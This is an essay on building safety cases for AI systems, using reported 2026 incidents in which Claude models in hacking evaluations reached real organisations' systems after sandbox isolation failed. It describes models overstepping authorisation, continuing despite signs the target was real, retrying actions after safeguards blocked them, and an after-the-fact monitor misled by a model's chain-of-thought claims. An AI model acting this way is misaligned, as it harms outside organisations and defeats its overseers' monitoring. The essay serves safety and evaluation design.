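*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), suggests a reason to depart from traditional safety cases, which depend on precise specifications and predictable behaviour: developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. That is a good reason to add new kinds of evidence and update the case often, but not to wait until release to start it, because a model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it.

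### The tests that were not isolated

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. To measure the models' full ability, the companies switch off safeguards that would normally block hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

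Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The report and Anthropic's later accounts also reveal assumptions that nobody had stated to the models or listed as conditions for the tests.

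| Assumption | Stated or implicit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has no connection to the internet | Stated | It had one |
| Anthropic and its partner have the same understanding of the environment | Implicit | They misunderstood each other |
| The model can reach its fictional target | Implicit | In some runs it could not, so it looked elsewhere |
| Fictional names do not match anything real | Implicit | One fictional company shared its name with a real website |
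| A model that encounters real systems will stop | Implicit | Only one of the three models did |
| Someone will notice if isolation fails | Implicit | Nobody did for months |

The failure came to light after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This led Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three by the time of the report, and neither had detected anything.

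The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

The missing isolation was easy to overlook because unauthorised access occurred in only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search, or about 1 in 23,500. An indicator that counted only harmful outcomes would have shown almost no problems, because a model that solves its puzzle without looking outside does no harm even if the internet is available. Trying to connect to an outside server before the first run could have revealed the fault.

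The models' instructions also weakened a possible second safeguard. A model that encounters a real system might recognise it and stop, but these models had been told that no real system was within reach. The same false assumption therefore affected both the environment and what the models were told about it. In August Anthropic advised evaluators to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply when the isolation fails, rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access").

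### A second assumption about what models believe

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It based this mainly on the models' chains of thought. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence, and attributed the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

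Anthropic re-ran the models from various points in the recorded tests after changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If it was acting on that belief, signs that the setting was real should have changed what it did. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that it lacked authorisation.

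The third model had stopped by itself, which the July report treated as an encouraging sign, but the model continued in most of the re-runs. A safety case should therefore not assume that a model will notice an isolation failure and stop.

Anthropic also tested whether monitors would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews records afterwards, part of the system described in the August risk report, would have caught two incidents but probably not the one involving Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1 per cent of that model's actions, because it also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

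These findings come from the company whose models and tests failed. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### A specimen entry for the isolation assumption

A safety case could record the isolation assumption as follows. The checks before each run, the supervised escape attempt and the automatic stop are among the practices Anthropic adopted or asked its partners to adopt in August. The second barrier during runs, the probe and all the figures are illustrative.

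| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | During a test, nothing the model controls can reach any outside system except the interface through which the model itself runs |
| Owner | A named engineer at the AI company, even if a partner built the environment |
| Evidence | Before each run, engineers check the settings and try to reach an outside server. Before each series, the model tries to escape under close supervision |
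| Uncertainty class | Any fault in the inner barrier, known or unknown, provided that the outer barrier works |
| Indicator | Every minute, a probe inside the environment tries to reach a sensor between the barriers and a server outside both. A single success is a breach |
| Detection delay | Up to 1 minute if the probe can use the open route; otherwise unknown |
| Fallback | A switch outside both barriers cuts all connections, stops every test with the same settings and alerts the owner |
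| Risk if it fails | Up to 100 harmful runs per environment if nobody notices |

The two barriers give the system a safety margin. If the probe reaches the sensor between them, the inner barrier has failed but the model is still isolated, so engineers can stop the test before harm occurs. If the probe reaches the outside server, the statement itself is false. Even the first case counts as a breach in the entry, for the same reason that ModelPlex raises an alarm before the tank overflows.

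A one-minute delay is short compared with the 10 to 34 hours each run in the incidents lasted. But a model can send a message in less than a second, so the probe cannot guarantee that nothing gets out once both barriers are open. To guarantee that, a monitor would have to check each action before it happens, as the one Anthropic introduced in August does, and recognise every harmful action.

The risk depends heavily on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose each has a fault in 1 of 100 environments. If the faults are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000. But the same engineers may have set up both barriers from the same mistaken instructions. If one in ten faults in the inner barrier also affects the outer one, both fail in about 1 of 1,000 environments. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that failures of diverse components are independent.

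Suppose the company runs 100 tests in each environment and, in the worst case, every test without isolation causes harm. If isolation fails in 1 of every 1,000 environments, the average is 0.1 harmful runs per environment. If the probe and the switch prevent all harm in 19 of 20 such failures, the average falls to 0.005, or 5 harmful runs per 1,000 environments. This average doesn't show that nearly all environments would have no harmful runs, while one with an undetected fault could have 100. The entry should therefore give both the probability of failure and the damage if it happens.

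Data on how models behave could lower the worst case, but only with the further assumption that test results apply to real systems. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The figures for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 per cent. An auditing program was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. The newer models, however, acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that the setting was fake. Nobody knows how well the figures apply to real systems, so the specimen assumes 100 per cent.

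A company could reduce the damage without knowing anything about the cause. If it ran 10 tests and reviewed the network records before starting the other 90, a fault found in the review could affect at most 10 runs.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 would be hard to support with data, since that would again take about 3,000 independent observations without a failure, here 3,000 environments. A hundred runs with the same settings count as one environment, because they would share any fault in those settings. So the company would have to rely mostly on the design of the barriers.

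### Safety cases that change with the system

An entry like this can become outdated within weeks. Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals for dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. In their version, a program called a builder updates the safety case after each round of design or testing. A validator, for use by a government body or an accredited third party, checks that the evidence is authentic and that safeguards still work. A registry keeps every approved version so auditors can trace what changed.

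The idea resembles the safety performance indicators used for self-driving cars, but AI systems can change more suddenly. Lee and colleagues point out that a company may build its product on a model that another company can update without notice. After an update, the evidence for the old version no longer applies.

A dynamic safety case could mark the isolation assumption as unknown whenever someone changes the settings, the partner or the model. A new model matters even if the environment stays the same, because a more capable model may escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor. Tests could resume only after engineers had renewed the evidence for isolation.

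A dynamic case might still have missed the failure in 2026. If its live measurements had been test scores and counts of reported harm, they would have looked normal from January to July. It would have needed to measure isolation directly, and someone would have had to think of including that. Automatic updates could also make "paper safety" worse if people stop reading a document that always appears current.

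Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This is a useful example of an AI product in a defined setting, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for a frontier model under development.

### False alarms, gaming and secrecy

Monitors are hardest to use when they flag behaviour that is normal for the task. Anthropic found that the classifiers that block hacking in its public products would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. It doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because those tests ask the model to hack, so the classifiers raise too many alarms. In each incident, they flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps, including many before the model had reached the internet. A probe for internet access avoids this problem because it should never succeed in an isolated environment.

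Searching old records also takes a lot of work. The first stage of the search through 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. That is 2.3 million for each of the four incidents, and only an AI model could review so many. People who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic reports that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use for too long.

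Models can also learn to evade a monitor, especially if developers train them in environments where the monitor penalizes them. Anthropic modified its escape monitor for use in training to avoid encouraging this. A model may try to evade a monitor even without such training. In a few re-runs where a product safeguard blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried similar actions again, though only with simple changes. Measurements that do not depend on the model's account of itself, such as network traffic, are harder to influence in this way.

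Companies have incentives to make a safety case look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues note that public scoring may encourage commitments made mainly for reputation. They cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model) even though it had committed to share its test results.

Outsiders can check such claims only if they see the evidence, and companies often have reasons to withhold it. Anthropic kept most of its transcripts of the incidents private to protect the affected organisations, and published one with light redactions. A detailed description of a sandbox could also help someone break it. Giving an independent investigator confidential access solves part of this problem, but only if the investigator can publish its conclusions freely. All twelve companies scored 0 per cent for committing not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

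### Assumptions that nobody listed

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

Other incidents that summer violated different assumptions. OpenAI's models left their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, so a check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. The specimen entry covers such a flaw in the inner barrier but not one that affects both barriers. Anthropic reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. An isolation entry would not have applied to those tests, which depended instead on the assumption that the model would stay within its assigned task.

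Defeaters help only with doubts that someone raises. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend planning for recovery as well as prevention, including recovery from events outside the range the designers considered, which they regard as much harder than coping with expected faults. They also favour simple guards that monitor a few external quantities, because such guards do not require understanding the system inside in detail. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic can contain a model whether the problem is a wrong setting, an unknown flaw or the model ignoring its instructions. The limit does not help if a single short message is enough to cause harm, or if the traffic passes through a connection the guard does not monitor.
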